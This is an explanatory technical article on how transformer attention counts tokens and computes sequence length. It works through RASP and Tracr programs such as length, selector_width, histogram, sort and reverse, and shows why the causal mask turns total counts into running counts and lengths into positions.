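# How transformers count tokens and compute sequence length, and why the RASP length program needs future tokens

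## Attention, the causal mask and the RASP language

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, and processes all of its elements in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models are now based on it. A transformer may have to count all the elements in its input, or only those that are the letter "l". The difficulty of such tasks depends on which parts of the sequence can pass information to which others.

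*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP), a small programming language for describing computations that a transformer's layers can carry out. RASP's standard program for computing input length returns the correct length when tokens can attend to later tokens. In transformers with a causal mask, including the models behind today's chatbots, the same program returns each token's position instead.

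### Tokens, positions and layers

The input is a sequence of tokens. A token could be a single character or a whole word, but *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the usual practice as in between, with tokens for common fragments such as "cious", "ing" and "pre", as well as single characters and short frequent words. The examples here use one character per token, so "hey" has length n = 3, with tokens at positions 0, 1 and 2.

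Many models also put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which stands for no text, in front of the input. It is useful for counting because every input has exactly one, always in the same place.

The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Attention, which passes information between positions, does not use order by itself, so shuffling the tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way. Phuong and Hutter compare the result to a "bag of words". To supply the order, models usually add a positional encoding, a second vector that depends on the position, to each token's vector. Vaswani and colleagues built theirs from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. Other models learn one vector per position, which fixes a maximum length in advance.

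Theorists have more freedom in choosing positional encodings, and their choice affects what a transformer has to count. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) lists encodings from the theoretical literature that include the position i itself and the fraction i/n, where n is the sequence length. A network that has both can recover n at any position after the first by dividing i by i/n, without counting anything. So a theorem about transformers that count means little unless one knows which positional encoding it assumes.

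The input then passes through the layers, six in each half of the original design. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part is a small network that the layer applies separately and identically to every position, so at position 2 it uses only the vector at position 2. Information can move between positions only through attention.

A transformer outputs one vector per input token, so it preserves the length of its input. The slides for a practical session on RASP, also titled *Thinking Like Transformers*, explain that a transformer generates text of any length through a loop around the network. The loop appends the prediction at the last position to the input and runs the network again.

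### Attention as an average

An attention head is one unit of attention, and a layer usually has several. For each position that receives information (the query position), the head computes a query vector. For each position it might read from (a key position), it computes a key vector and a value vector. The score of key position j is the dot product of the query with that key, divided by a constant that keeps the numbers moderate. The softmax function then turns scores into weights:

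```
weight on j = exp(score of j) / (sum of exp(score) over all key positions)
```

The head's output is a weighted average of the value vectors, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. If the values are 10, 20 and 30 and their scores are all equal, the output is 20.

An average does not show how many values went into it. The average of three fives is 5, and so is the average of three hundred fives. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) examines how this affects a network that must count the cells of the same colour in a grid. Suppose a head picks out exactly the N matching cells, each with value 1. Softmax gives each of these cells the weight 1/N, so the weighted sum is 1 whatever N is, and the feed-forward network, which processes one token at a time, does not receive N. Without softmax, each matching cell would have weight 1, and the sum would be N.

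*Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) makes the same point more generally. Any component that all tokens share has a total weight of one in the average, so it carries no information about the count. Vaswani and colleagues had noted in 2017 that averaging reduces the "effective resolution" of attention. They addressed this by running several heads in parallel, which lets a layer take several different averages, although each head still computes only an average.

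Softmax attention divides by the sum of its weights, which makes counting harder. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) compares it with an unnormalized version on the task of counting the spaces in a text. In the unnormalized version, every space adds the same vector to the output, so a fixed linear formula gives the exact count at any length. Under softmax, the output stays inside the triangle whose corners are the vectors for a space, a letter and the end marker, however long the text grows.

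Averaging preserves proportions but not counts. If a value is 1 at every "a" and 0 elsewhere, its even average is one half over both "ab" and "aabb", which is the exact share of "a"s but not their number. A proportion can still be used to recover the sequence length. If exactly one of n positions has the value 1 and the others have 0, the even average is 1/n, which a feed-forward network can turn into n. RASP's length program relies on this method. The BOS token is a natural choice for the position with value 1, and Weiss and colleagues suggest that separator tokens in trained models may serve this purpose too. A fixed signal from a "neutral" position becomes weaker as a head attends to more positions, so the number of positions can be inferred from the signal's strength.

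### Bidirectional attention and the causal mask

So far every position could attend to every other, which is called bidirectional attention. The causal mask limits each position to attending to itself and earlier positions. The two tables below show the attention weights for "hey" when all the scores are equal, with a row for each query position and a column for each key position.

Bidirectional attention:

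| | h | e | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **h** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **e** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **y** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Causal mask:

| | h | e | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **h** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **e** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **y** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

To apply the mask, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those positions, in the upper right corner of the attention matrix, get no weight. The softmax then divides by the sum of the remaining exponentials, so each row still adds up to one. This raises the remaining weights by a different factor in each row. The row for "h" puts all its weight on "h", while the row for "y" is unchanged because it has no later positions to mask.

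The mask is needed because language models learn by predicting the next token at each position, and with bidirectional attention the model could read that token directly from the input. As Phuong and Hutter explain, the mask makes the outputs up to position t depend only on the inputs up to t, so the model can use them to predict token t+1.

The causal mask also reduces the computation needed to generate text. According to the practical-session slides of *Thinking Like Transformers*, a bidirectional transformer would probably work in the generating loop too, perhaps even better, but each new token could change the outputs at all earlier positions, so the model would have to redo the whole computation every time.

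The original transformer used both kinds of attention. Its encoder read the source sentence bidirectionally, and its decoder wrote the translation under a causal mask. Later models mostly kept one half:

- **Encoders.** Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, presented the best-known example, a model for tasks such as classifying sentences and finding answers in a passage. Since next-token prediction would be trivial for a bidirectional model, they trained it to recover hidden words instead. They called this a "masked language model", which is unfortunate here, because that mask hides input tokens and has nothing to do with the causal mask.
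- **Decoders.** The GPT models belong here, and Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, describe decoder-only transformers as the backbone of most frontier language models.

Encoders and decoders differ less than their names suggest. Strobl and colleagues define a decoder as an encoder with the causal mask in its attention, and Phuong and Hutter likewise treat the mask as the main architectural difference between BERT and GPT.

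### RASP on a three-letter word

Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, have long had an abstract counterpart in finite automata. Weiss and colleagues wanted something comparable for transformers. In RASP nearly everything is a function from an input sequence to an output sequence of the same length, which they call an s-op. Two s-ops come for free, and the other operations build new ones out of them. Here is each kind at work on "hey", with T and F for true and false:

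| RASP expression | Result on "hey" | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | [h, e, y] | token vectors at the input |
| `indices` | [0, 1, 2] | positional encoding |
| `indices + 1` | [1, 2, 3] | feed-forward network |
| `a = select(indices, indices, <)` | [F, F, F], [T, F, F], [T, T, F] | attention pattern of a head |
| `aggregate(a, indices + 1)` | [0, 1, 1.5] | the head's weighted average |

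The third row is an elementwise operation, which changes the value at each position using only what that position already has. RASP allows any such operation because a large enough feed-forward network can approximate practically any function.

`select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison, and produces a selector, a table of true and false values with a row for each query position. In the example an entry is true when the key's index is smaller than the query's. Position 0 therefore selects nothing, position 1 selects position 0, and position 2 selects positions 0 and 1. (The general formula in the paper's overview has rows and columns the other way round, but its worked examples follow the layout used here.)

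`aggregate` then goes through the selector row by row and averages the values at the selected positions. With the values [1, 2, 3], position 1 gets 1 and position 2 gets the average of 1 and 2, which is 1.5. Position 0 selects no positions, so it gets the default value 0.

Weiss and colleagues explain that in a real head, the selected positions would have similar scores and all the others strongly negative ones, so the selected positions would share the weight evenly. The empty row has no direct counterpart in a real head. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) observes that softmax weights must sum to one even where no token is worth attending to. A real head therefore always averages something.

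RASP also provides `selector_width`, which returns the number of positions that a selector picks out in each row. Applied to the selector that matches equal tokens, it turns "hello" into [1, 1, 2, 2, 1], because "l" occurs twice. The operation is itself built from selects and aggregates. The length is also available by name, and other programs use it. For example, reversing "hey" puts the token from position 2 at position 0, and that source position can be computed only as n − 0 − 1, where n is the length.

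A RASP program also gives an estimate of the size of a transformer that could run it. Each `aggregate` needs an attention head in a later layer than the ones that produced its inputs, and elementwise operations go into the earliest layer where their inputs are available. The original tool produces only this plan, but a later compiler, Tracr, produces actual weights.

RASP code from different sources may define `aggregate` differently. In a blog post also titled *Thinking Like Transformers*, Rush and Weiss (2023) present RASPy, a Python version in which `aggregate` adds up the selected values instead of averaging them. The length can then be computed in a single step by adding a 1 from every position. This hides the difficulty of counting with averages, and Rush and Weiss warn that RASPy may understate the number of layers in an averaging model by a factor of two. Other dialects have changed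 other details but kept the core. For example, the dialect that *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses to translate trained networks back into readable programs still consists of selectors, aggregation and elementwise operations.

Weiss and colleagues designed RASP as a model of the transformer encoder, so it assumes bidirectional attention, and `select` allows a position to choose later ones. A programmer can restrict a single selector to the current and earlier positions by writing `select(indices, indices, <=)`, as several programs in the paper do. The causal mask applies this restriction to every selector. Weiss and colleagues describe sparse attention as permanently setting some entries of every selector to false, and the causal mask also fits that description. It sets n(n − 1)/2 of the n² entries to false, or three of the nine for "hey".

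### Running counts and total counts

"The transformer counts the tokens" can mean three different things, because the output has a slot for every position and one has to say what belongs in each. For "hello":

| What the model outputs | Number of "l"s | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Total count at every position | [2, 2, 2, 2, 2] | [5, 5, 5, 5, 5] |
| Total count at the last position only | [–, –, –, –, 2] | [–, –, –, –, 5] |
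| Running count at every position | [0, 0, 1, 2, 2] | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] |

A running count is the number of matching tokens up to and including the current position. In the length computation, every token matches, so the running count is the current token's position, counted from 1.

RASP's built-in `length` returns a total at every position, but much of the literature looks at only one position. Barbero and colleagues analyse the representation of the last token, which a language model uses to predict the next one. Most of the theoretical work that Strobl and colleagues survey also reads the answer at the last position, and *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) states the same convention for C-RASP, a later formal language for transformers with a causal mask. BERT is an exception. For classification, Devlin and colleagues read the answer from a special token at the front, which works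 only because BERT's attention is bidirectional. Under a causal mask, the first position can attend only to itself.

The last entry of a running count is the total, so a model that produces the running count also solves the last-position task. Producing the total at every position is a stricter requirement. At position 0 of "hello", the output must be 2, but with a causal mask the model can only use the "h" there.

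## How the length and counting programs work

RASP's length program marks one position with a 1, averages over the whole input to get 1/n, and inverts the result. The program for counting selected tokens works the same way, with a correction added. Weiss and colleagues wrote both programs for bidirectional attention.

### Length from one marked position

The length program has two lines:

```
select_all = select(1, 1, ==)
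length = 1 / aggregate(select_all, indicator(indices == 0))
```

`indicator` turns true into 1 and false into 0. On "hello", the steps give:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| `indices` | [0, 1, 2, 3, 4] |
| `indices == 0` | [T, F, F, F, F] |
| `indicator(indices == 0)` | [1, 0, 0, 0, 0] |
| `select_all` | five rows of [T, T, T, T, T] |
| `aggregate(select_all, ...)` | [0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2] |
| `1 / aggregate(...)` | [5, 5, 5, 5, 5] |

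RASP treats a constant as an s-op with the same value at every position. `select(1, 1, ==)` therefore compares 1 with 1 for every pair of positions, so every entry is true. A real attention head does this by giving all five positions equal scores, so each has a weight of 1/5. Each query position then receives 1/5 × 1 from position 0 and nothing from the other four.

The letters don't affect these numbers. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) work through the same program on "abcde" in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* and get the same numbers. They also map the program onto a transformer, where the first layer's attention produces the 0.2s and its feed-forward part takes the reciprocal. The whole program needs one layer with one head.

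The program marks position 0 because every input has one. If it marked position 3 instead, it would still return 5 on "hello", but "hey" has no position 3, so the average would be 0, which has no reciprocal.

The number of marked positions, k, also has to be known in advance, because the average is k/n. For example, marking the "l"s in "hello" gives their share, 2/5 or 0.4, but you can't recover the length 5 from 0.4 without knowing that there are two "l"s. Marking only position 0 avoids this problem because k is then always 1.

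Multiplying the length by the share of "l"s gives their count, here 5 × 2/5 = 2. This doesn't require another head, because RASP's compiler can merge aggregations that use the same selector in the same layer. A single head can therefore output both 1/n and c/n, where n is the length and c is the number of "l"s. The feed-forward network then divides c/n by 1/n to get c.

Weiss and colleagues do something similar in a program that checks whether parentheses balance. At each position, the program averages over that position and the earlier ones, then multiplies by `indices + 1`, the number of positions in the average. For the "l"s in "hello", the shares [0, 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5] become the running count [0, 0, 1, 2, 2]. This program uses no marked position or reciprocal because the positional encoding already supplies the multiplier.

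### Counting what a selector picks out

Multiplying a share by a known number works when each position averages over the whole input or over everything up to itself, but not for a selector such as `select(tokens, tokens, ==)`, where each position selects the tokens equal to its own. In "hello", the row for "h" selects one position and each row for "l" selects two. The program is supposed to compute these numbers, so it cannot multiply by them as if they were already known.

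Averaging the mark at position 0 over a row lets us find the row's width, w, only if the row includes position 0. In that case the average is 1/w, and its reciprocal is w. Otherwise the average is 0 whatever w is. This happens for both "l"s in "hello", which select positions 2 and 3.

`selector_width` gets around this by forcing position 0 into every row and correcting the result afterwards. Slightly condensed, the program is:

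```
light0 = indicator(indices == 0)
or0    = sel or  select(indices, 0, ==)
and0   = sel and select(indices, 0, ==)

width  = 1 / aggregate(or0, light0) - 1 + aggregate(and0, light0, 0)
```

`sel` is the selector whose width we want. In `or0`, every row contains position 0 and whatever `sel` selects in that row. In `and0`, a row contains position 0 if `sel` selects it in that row, and is otherwise empty. The last argument of the second `aggregate` is the default value for empty rows.

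To see that this always gives w, let s be 1 if `sel` includes position 0 in the given row, and 0 if it does not. The row of `or0` then contains w − s + 1 positions. Exactly one of them carries a 1, so:

```
average over or0        = 1 / (w - s + 1)
reciprocal, minus 1     = w - s
average over and0       = s
sum                     = w
```

Here is the calculation at positions 0 and 2 of "hello", for the number of tokens equal to the current one:

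| | Position 0 ("h") | Position 2 ("l") |
|---|---|---|
| `sel` | [T, F, F, F, F] | [F, F, T, T, F] |
| `or0` | [T, F, F, F, F] | [T, F, T, T, F] |
| Average of `light0` over `or0` | 1 | 1/3 |
| Reciprocal | 1 | 3 |
| Minus 1 | 0 | 2 |
| `and0` | [T, F, F, F, F] | [F, F, F, F, F] |
| Average of `light0` over `and0` | 1 | 0 (default) |
| Width | 1 | 2 |

At position 2, the "h" that the program forced into the row is not a match, so subtracting 1 leaves the correct count, 2. At position 0, the "h" is a match, so subtracting 1 wrongly removes it from the count, and `and0` adds the 1 back.

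The program also works for a row in which `sel` selects nothing, because `or0` then contains only position 0 and the result is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If `sel` is `select_all`, s is always 1, so the −1 and the +1 cancel. This leaves the length program, which therefore needs only one head.

### The head that a BOS token saves

In general, `selector_width` needs two heads, because it averages over two different selectors. Neither average depends on the other, so both heads fit in the same layer.

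With a BOS token at position 0, one head is enough. The BOS token is not part of the text, so it should never count, whether or not `sel` selects it. Subtracting 1 always removes it correctly, and nothing has to be added back. In "§hello", where § is the BOS token, the first "l" attends to §, "l" and "l". It receives 1/3, whose inverse is 3, and 3 − 1 = 2. The "h" attends to § and itself, so it receives 1/2 and gets 2 − 1 = 1.

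The programmer has to set `assume_bos` to true when the input starts with the beginning-of-sequence token, §. RASP's `length` has no such setting, so it counts § like any other token and returns 6 on "§hello".

Weiss and colleagues checked these head counts by training one-layer transformers to count equal tokens in inputs of up to 100 letters. With a BOS token, the best one-head model reached 100% accuracy. Without a BOS token, two-head models averaged 99.9% and one-head models averaged 91.9%, so the second head helped, but one head was enough for most positions. The attention pattern fully matched the program only with a BOS token.

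### From the program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that translates RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer, without any training. Tracr requires a BOS token in front of every input but hides it from the RASP program. It also treats selector width as a basic operation, which it translates directly into one attention head and a feed-forward network. Length is then just the width of a selector that is true everywhere. In RASP's notation, the `make_length` function in the documentation of DeepMind's *Tracr* amounts to:

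```
length = selector_width(select_all)
```

The length program in the example library that DeepMind (2022) published with the compiler returns 7 at every position of "abcdefg". The count excludes the BOS token.

The compiler gives a score of 1 to every pair that the selector picks out and 0 to every other pair. The BOS token gets a fixed score, or offset, of either 1 or 1/2. The compiler then multiplies all the scores by an "inverse temperature", 100 by default, before the softmax.

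With an offset of 1/2, the BOS token's final score is 50, far below the 100 of a selected token and far above the 0 of an unselected one. The BOS token therefore gets practically all the attention if the row is empty, which is when RASP would return a default value, and practically none otherwise. Without the offset, the head would average over every position when the row is empty.

With an offset of 1, the BOS token ties with the selected tokens and always gets an equal share of attention. Counting needs this setting, which has the same effect as `or0`.

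**Values.** The BOS token has the value 1 and every other token has 0. If the selector picks out w tokens, the head's output is

```
x = 1 / (1 + w)
```

and the feed-forward network computes

```
w = 1/x - 1
```

For the length of "hello", six positions share the attention, so x = 1/6 and w = 5. For the number of tokens equal to "l", x = 1/3 and w = 2.

**Temperature.** The factor of 100 is there because softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero. Suppose the row has m unselected tokens and the inverse temperature is β. Putting the scores into the softmax formula gives

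```
1/x - 1 = w + m · exp(-β)
```

so each unselected token adds exp(−β) to the count. At the first "l" of "hello", w = 2 and m = 3. With β = 1, each of the three other letters would count as 0.37 of an "l", and the result would be 3.10. With β = 100, the error is about 10⁻⁴³.

**Reciprocal.** A feed-forward network has no division operation, so Tracr builds the network to look up w instead of calculating it. This works because the user specifies a maximum input length, which limits x to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to a known smallest value. The network sorts x into buckets around these values and outputs the right w for each. A model compiled for at most five tokens has no bucket for a count of six. Higher counts also have narrower buckets, so rounding eventually becomes a problem.

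The head and the feed-forward network also run at the BOS position, where they would produce a meaningless count, so Tracr adds a few weights that erase it.

The BOS token has another advantage that RASP's head counts do not show. RASP lets the programmer freely join two selectors with `or`, but an attention head cannot always do this. Consider `or0` on "hah", without a BOS token and with the final "h" as the query. The letter "h" occurs at positions 0 and 2, so `or0` should select both and give each half of the attention. Suppose the head adds 1 to the score for a matching letter and 1 for being at position 0. The scores are then 2, 0 and 1. When these scores are multiplied by 100, position 0 gets almost all the attention, and the average is 1 instead of 1/2. Even with the correct value from `and0`, the program returns 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, although "hah" contains two "h"s.

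Changing the scores does not make the shares equal again, because position 0 would need the same total score whether or not its letter matches, while at every other position a match has to raise the score. A head that adds a score for the letter to a score for the position cannot do both. Lindner and colleagues prove more generally that, apart from some special cases, a single head cannot compute the `or` of two selectors that read separate parts of the vectors.

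The BOS token avoids the conflict because it never matches an ordinary letter. Its score comes only from the fixed offset, which the compiler can set equal to the score of a match. Without a BOS token, an earlier feed-forward network could assign a separate code to every combination of letter and position, but this takes many more dimensions. RASP's figure of one layer with two heads for this case is therefore an optimistic description of how the program would run. The models that Weiss and colleagues trained at that size solved the task, but evidently in some other way.

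### Reading the last position's index

A position can also compute the length by attending only to the last position instead of averaging over the whole input. Indices run from 0 to n − 1, so adding 1 to the last index gives the length.

The difficulty is finding the last position. Weiss and colleagues select it in one of their parentheses programs with `select(indices, length - 1, ==)`, but that needs the length first. Ordinary RASP selectors offer no direct alternative, because `select` evaluates each pair of positions separately, and whether a position is last depends on which other positions exist. Softmax does compare positions, since a higher score at one lowers the weight of all the others.

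To capture this, Weiss and colleagues describe two theoretical additions to RASP. `score` multiplies a number at the key position by a number at the query position, and `select_best` keeps only the selected position with the highest score. They use these to match closing brackets with opening ones, but the same operations would also give the length:

```
last   = select_best(select_all, score(indices, 1))
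length = aggregate(last, indices) + 1
```

On "hello", each row of scores is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4], so `select_best` keeps position 4. `aggregate` reads that position's index, and adding 1 gives the length, 5. Trained models may use something like this. In a transformer that Weiss and colleagues trained to reverse sequences, the first head gave more weight to the last position instead of spreading its attention evenly.

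A real attention head would need large enough gaps between the scores to put nearly all its weight on the last position. With scores of 0 to 4, softmax gives that position only 64% of the weight. The average index is 3.45, so the computed length is 4.45 instead of 5. Multiplying the scores by 10 brings the computed length to 4.99995.

The averaging method only needs a positional encoding that identifies position 0, but it produces 1/n, which becomes harder to distinguish from the values for neighbouring lengths as n grows. The last-index method produces n directly, but it needs an encoding that lets the head compute a score that keeps rising along the whole input and also read the index as a number.

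### Adding instead of averaging

RASPy, the Python variant whose attention adds instead of averaging, needs no marked position and no reciprocal. Length and the count of equal tokens each take one line:

```python
length = (key(1) == query(1)).value(1)
hist   = (key(tokens) == query(tokens)).value(1)
```

Comparing `key` with `query` creates a selector, and `.value(1)` adds a 1 for each selected position. On "hello", the length program returns [5, 5, 5, 5, 5] and the counting program returns [1, 1, 2, 2, 1]. If `.value(1)` averaged the 1s instead of adding them, both programs would return 1 at every position.

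An averaging head can imitate this if it has a BOS token. Suppose the head always attends to the BOS token along with the w selected tokens, and suppose it carries two values. One is the number to add up, which is 0 at the BOS token. The other is the BOS marker, which is 1 at the BOS token and 0 elsewhere. The head then outputs:

```
average of the numbers     = sum / (1 + w)
average of the BOS marker  = 1 / (1 + w)
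```

Dividing the upper line by the lower line gives the sum. For example, the "l"s in "hello" have indices 2 and 3. Averaging these with the BOS token's 0 gives 5/3, and averaging the marker over the same three tokens gives 1/3. Dividing 5/3 by 1/3 gives 5, the sum of the two indices.

The imitation therefore takes one head and one division, which the same layer's feed-forward network can perform. RASP allows any elementwise operation, so under its rules the factor of two in Rush and Weiss's warning about RASPy's layer counts looks like a cautious upper bound. The division still matters in a real network because it becomes difficult for large counts.

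### Histogram, sort and reverse

The **histogram** program, which gives the frequency of each position's token, applies `selector_width` to the selector for equal tokens:

```
same_token = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same_token)
```

DeepMind's library also has a program that counts one particular token. Its selector checks whether the key is that token and ignores the query, so all the rows are identical. For "l" in "hello", it returns the total count at every position, [2, 2, 2, 2, 2].

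A program can also count the results of an earlier count. For each token, Weiss and colleagues' "double histogram" returns the number of distinct tokens that occur as often as that token does. For "hello" it returns [3, 3, 1, 1, 3], since "h", "e" and "o" each occur once and only "l" occurs twice. The program computes `hist` and marks the first occurrence of each token. Each position then selects the marked positions with the same `hist` value as its own, and `selector_width` counts them. This selection depends on the finished histogram, so it must happen in a second layer.

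The **sort** program uses a count as an address. A token's place in the sorted sequence is the number of tokens that belong before it:

```
smaller    = select(tokens, tokens, <)
             or (select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <))
target_pos = selector_width(smaller)
sorted     = aggregate(select(target_pos, indices, ==), tokens)
```

When "hello" is sorted alphabetically, `target_pos` is [1, 0, 2, 3, 4]. Only "e" sorts before "h", so "h" goes to position 1. In the last line, each position selects the token whose target equals its own index, and the result is "ehllo". The part after `or` breaks ties by input order. Without it, both "l"s would have the target 2, and position 3 would have no token to select.

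Tracr does not allow selectors to be combined in this way, so DeepMind's version breaks ties by changing the numbers it sorts. It adds a small multiple of the index to each key. With integer keys and a maximum length of 5, the input [2, 4, 1, 2] becomes [2, 4.2, 1.4, 2.6]. The additions stay below 1, so they never move a number past a larger one, but they do separate the two 2s. The targets are [1, 3, 0, 2] and the output is [1, 2, 2, 4]. (The program printed by Lindner and colleagues compares with `<=`, which would count each token itself and start the targets at 1. The library uses `<`.)

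Sorting by frequency combines the histogram and sorting programs. It uses the negative of each token's histogram value as the sorting key, so [2, 4, 2, 1] becomes [2, 2, 4, 1]. This takes three layers, one to compute the frequencies, one to compute the target positions and one to move the tokens.

Attention in a Tracr model can match only categorical values, so a count used as an address must be categorical. The model stores each categorical value as a vector with a single 1 in the slot for that value. The feed-forward network therefore has to convert x into the vector with a 1 in the slot for w before the next head can use it. It also has to round counts such as 2.1, which have no slot.

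The **reverse** program is the simplest one that depends on the length:

```
opp_index = length - indices - 1
flip      = select(indices, opp_index, ==)
reverse   = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input "hello", `opp_index` is [4, 3, 2, 1, 0]. Position 0 selects position 4 and receives "o", position 1 selects position 3 and receives "l", and so on, so the output is "olleh". Because each row selects exactly one position, `aggregate` can pass the token on unchanged, without averaging letters.

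Smolensky and colleagues assign the program to two layers with one head each. The first layer computes the length and subtracts, and the second moves the tokens. DeepMind compiled the program for the tokens 1, 2 and 3. Given a BOS token followed by 1, 2, 3, the resulting transformer returned the BOS token followed by 3, 2, 1.

Reverse needs the exact length. If the first layer returned 4 instead of 5 on "hello", `opp_index` would be [3, 2, 1, 0, −1], and the output would be "lleh" with the "o" missing and nothing in the last place. Every position also needs the full length, including position 0, which uses it to locate the last token.

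## What the programs return under a causal mask

Reverse needs the full length at every position, but with a causal mask the length program gives it only at the last position. In an appendix to their paper on Tracr, Lindner and colleagues note that RASP assumes bidirectional attention, so programs generally need changes to work with causal attention. Their example is Weiss and colleagues' length program, which breaks because "it requires attending to future tokens".

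According to the same appendix, all the models in the paper's main text use bidirectional attention. They have no causal mask, so they are encoders by Strobl and colleagues' definition. Lindner and colleagues nevertheless describe Tracr's output in the abstract as "standard decoder-only transformer models", and in their announcement they call the architecture "GPT-like". "Decoder-only" here seems to mean a single stack of alternating attention and feed-forward layers, without a separate encoder.

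### How Tracr applies the mask

Tracr can also run programs causally. DeepMind's causal evaluator runs a RASP program as usual, but combines every selector with a lower-triangular table, which has 1s on and below the diagonal and 0s above it. An entry stays true only if the table has a 1 in the same place. This is what `select_all` becomes on "hey":

```
select_all      mask        result

T  T  T        1  0  0      T  F  F
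T  T  T        1  1  0      T  T  F
T  T  T        1  1  1      T  T  T
```

Nothing else changes, and `aggregate` averages over the positions left in each row. A separate setting makes the compiler produce attention heads with the same restriction.

Under a causal mask, each output depends only on the input up to its own position, so the outputs for "hey" are the last-position outputs for "h", "he" and "hey".

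The last row of the mask contains only 1s, so the last position can still attend to the whole input. A program with one attention layer still gives the right answer at that position. With more layers, the last position may read values that earlier positions computed under the mask, and those values may be wrong.

### Length becomes position

Here is the length program on "hello", with and without the mask:

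| Step | Bidirectional | Causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| Mark on position 0 | [1, 0, 0, 0, 0] | [1, 0, 0, 0, 0] |
| Number of positions in the average | [5, 5, 5, 5, 5] | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] |
| Average | [1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5] | [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5] |
| Reciprocal | [5, 5, 5, 5, 5] | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] |

The program still correctly counts the positions in the average, but the average no longer covers the whole input. A compiled Tracr model gives the same result. In a five-letter input, the first letter attends to the BOS token and itself, receives 1/2 and computes 2 − 1 = 1. The last letter attends to the BOS token and all five letters, receives 1/6 and computes 6 − 1 = 5.

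The other ways of computing length also return the position. RASPy adds up a 1 from every position it can attend to, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The method that looks for the highest index finds the current position's own index and adds 1. The next section proves that no causal transformer can compute the length at every position, so changing the program does not help.

The masked program returns something useful only because it marks the first token, which every position can attend to. If it marked the last token instead, the averages would be [0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5], and the first four would have no reciprocal.

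The result also depends on applying the mask before the softmax. If a model computed the attention weights over all five letters and then set the weights on later positions to zero, position 0 would keep its weight of 1/5 in every row, and the program would still return 5 everywhere. The softmax divides by a sum over all the positions, so every token would receive information about the full length.

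### Reverse has two separate problems

The reverse program computes `length - indices - 1` to find the position from which each token should come. Under the mask, the computed length is always the index plus 1, so this expression is 0 everywhere and every position copies the first token:

| Run on "hey" | Length used | Source position | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional | [3, 3, 3] | [2, 1, 0] | [y, e, h] |
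| Causal mask | [1, 2, 3] | [0, 0, 0] | [h, h, h] |
| Causal mask, true length supplied | [3, 3, 3] | [2, 1, 0] | [nothing, e, h] |

In the last row, the programmer has written the number 3 into the program in place of the computed length. The source positions are then correct, but position 0 needs the "y" at position 2, and the mask removes that entry from the selector:

```
selector        after the mask

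F  F  T         F  F  F
F  T  F         F  T  F
T  F  F         T  F  F
```

Even with the right length, a causal mask prevents the program from reversing the whole word. Position i needs the token at position n − 1 − i, which it can read only if that token is not later than i. Only positions in the second half of the word, and the middle position if the number of letters is odd, meet this condition, so "hello" becomes [nothing, nothing, l, e, h].

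When a head in a compiled model selects nothing, the BOS token gets all the attention and the head returns a default value. Without a BOS token, position 0 can attend only to itself, so the softmax gives "h" a weight of 1 and the output for "hey" is "heh".

A language model that writes the reversed word after the original doesn't have either problem. By the time it produces the "y", all three letters are earlier tokens.

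### Totals become running counts

`selector_width` adds position 0 to every row's selection and corrects the count afterwards. Position 0 is always available under the mask, so the method still counts correctly, but only the selected positions up to and including the current one.

Under a causal mask, the histogram of "hello" is [1, 1, 1, 2, 1] instead of [1, 1, 2, 2, 1]. The first "l" gets 1 because the second has not appeared yet. The masked histogram gives the right total at the last occurrence of each letter and a smaller number at earlier ones.

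DeepMind's program for counting one fixed token, `make_count`, changes in the same way. Here it counts the "a"s:

| Input | Documented output | Output under the mask |
|---|---|---|
| a, a, a, b, b, c | [3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3] | [1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3] |
| c, a, b, c | [1, 1, 1, 1] | [0, 1, 1, 1] |

Even so, the library lists `make_count` among the "programs that work under both causal and regular evaluation". A running count is a reasonable thing to want from a causal model, so perhaps "work" has a loose meaning here. But the histogram also becomes a running count, and DeepMind lists it among the programs that work only without the mask. Several other labels don't match what the programs return either:

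| Program | DeepMind's label | Effect of the mask |
|---|---|---|
| `make_hist` | Non-causal only | Total becomes running count |
| `make_count` | Both | Total becomes running count |
| `make_count_less_freq` | Both | Can be wrong even at the last position |
| `make_pair_balance` | Non-causal only | None |
| `make_frac_prevs` | Both | None |
| `shift_by` | Both | None for shifts to the right |

`make_frac_prevs` computes the share of matching tokens so far, using a selector that already excludes later positions. Lindner and colleagues note that the program no longer needs to exclude them with a causal mask. `make_pair_balance` uses `make_frac_prevs` to compute the shares of opening and closing brackets so far, then subtracts the closing share from the opening share. The mask therefore cannot change its output. On "a()b(c))" it returns [0, 1/2, 0, 0, 1/5, 1/6, 0, −1/8] with or without the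 mask.

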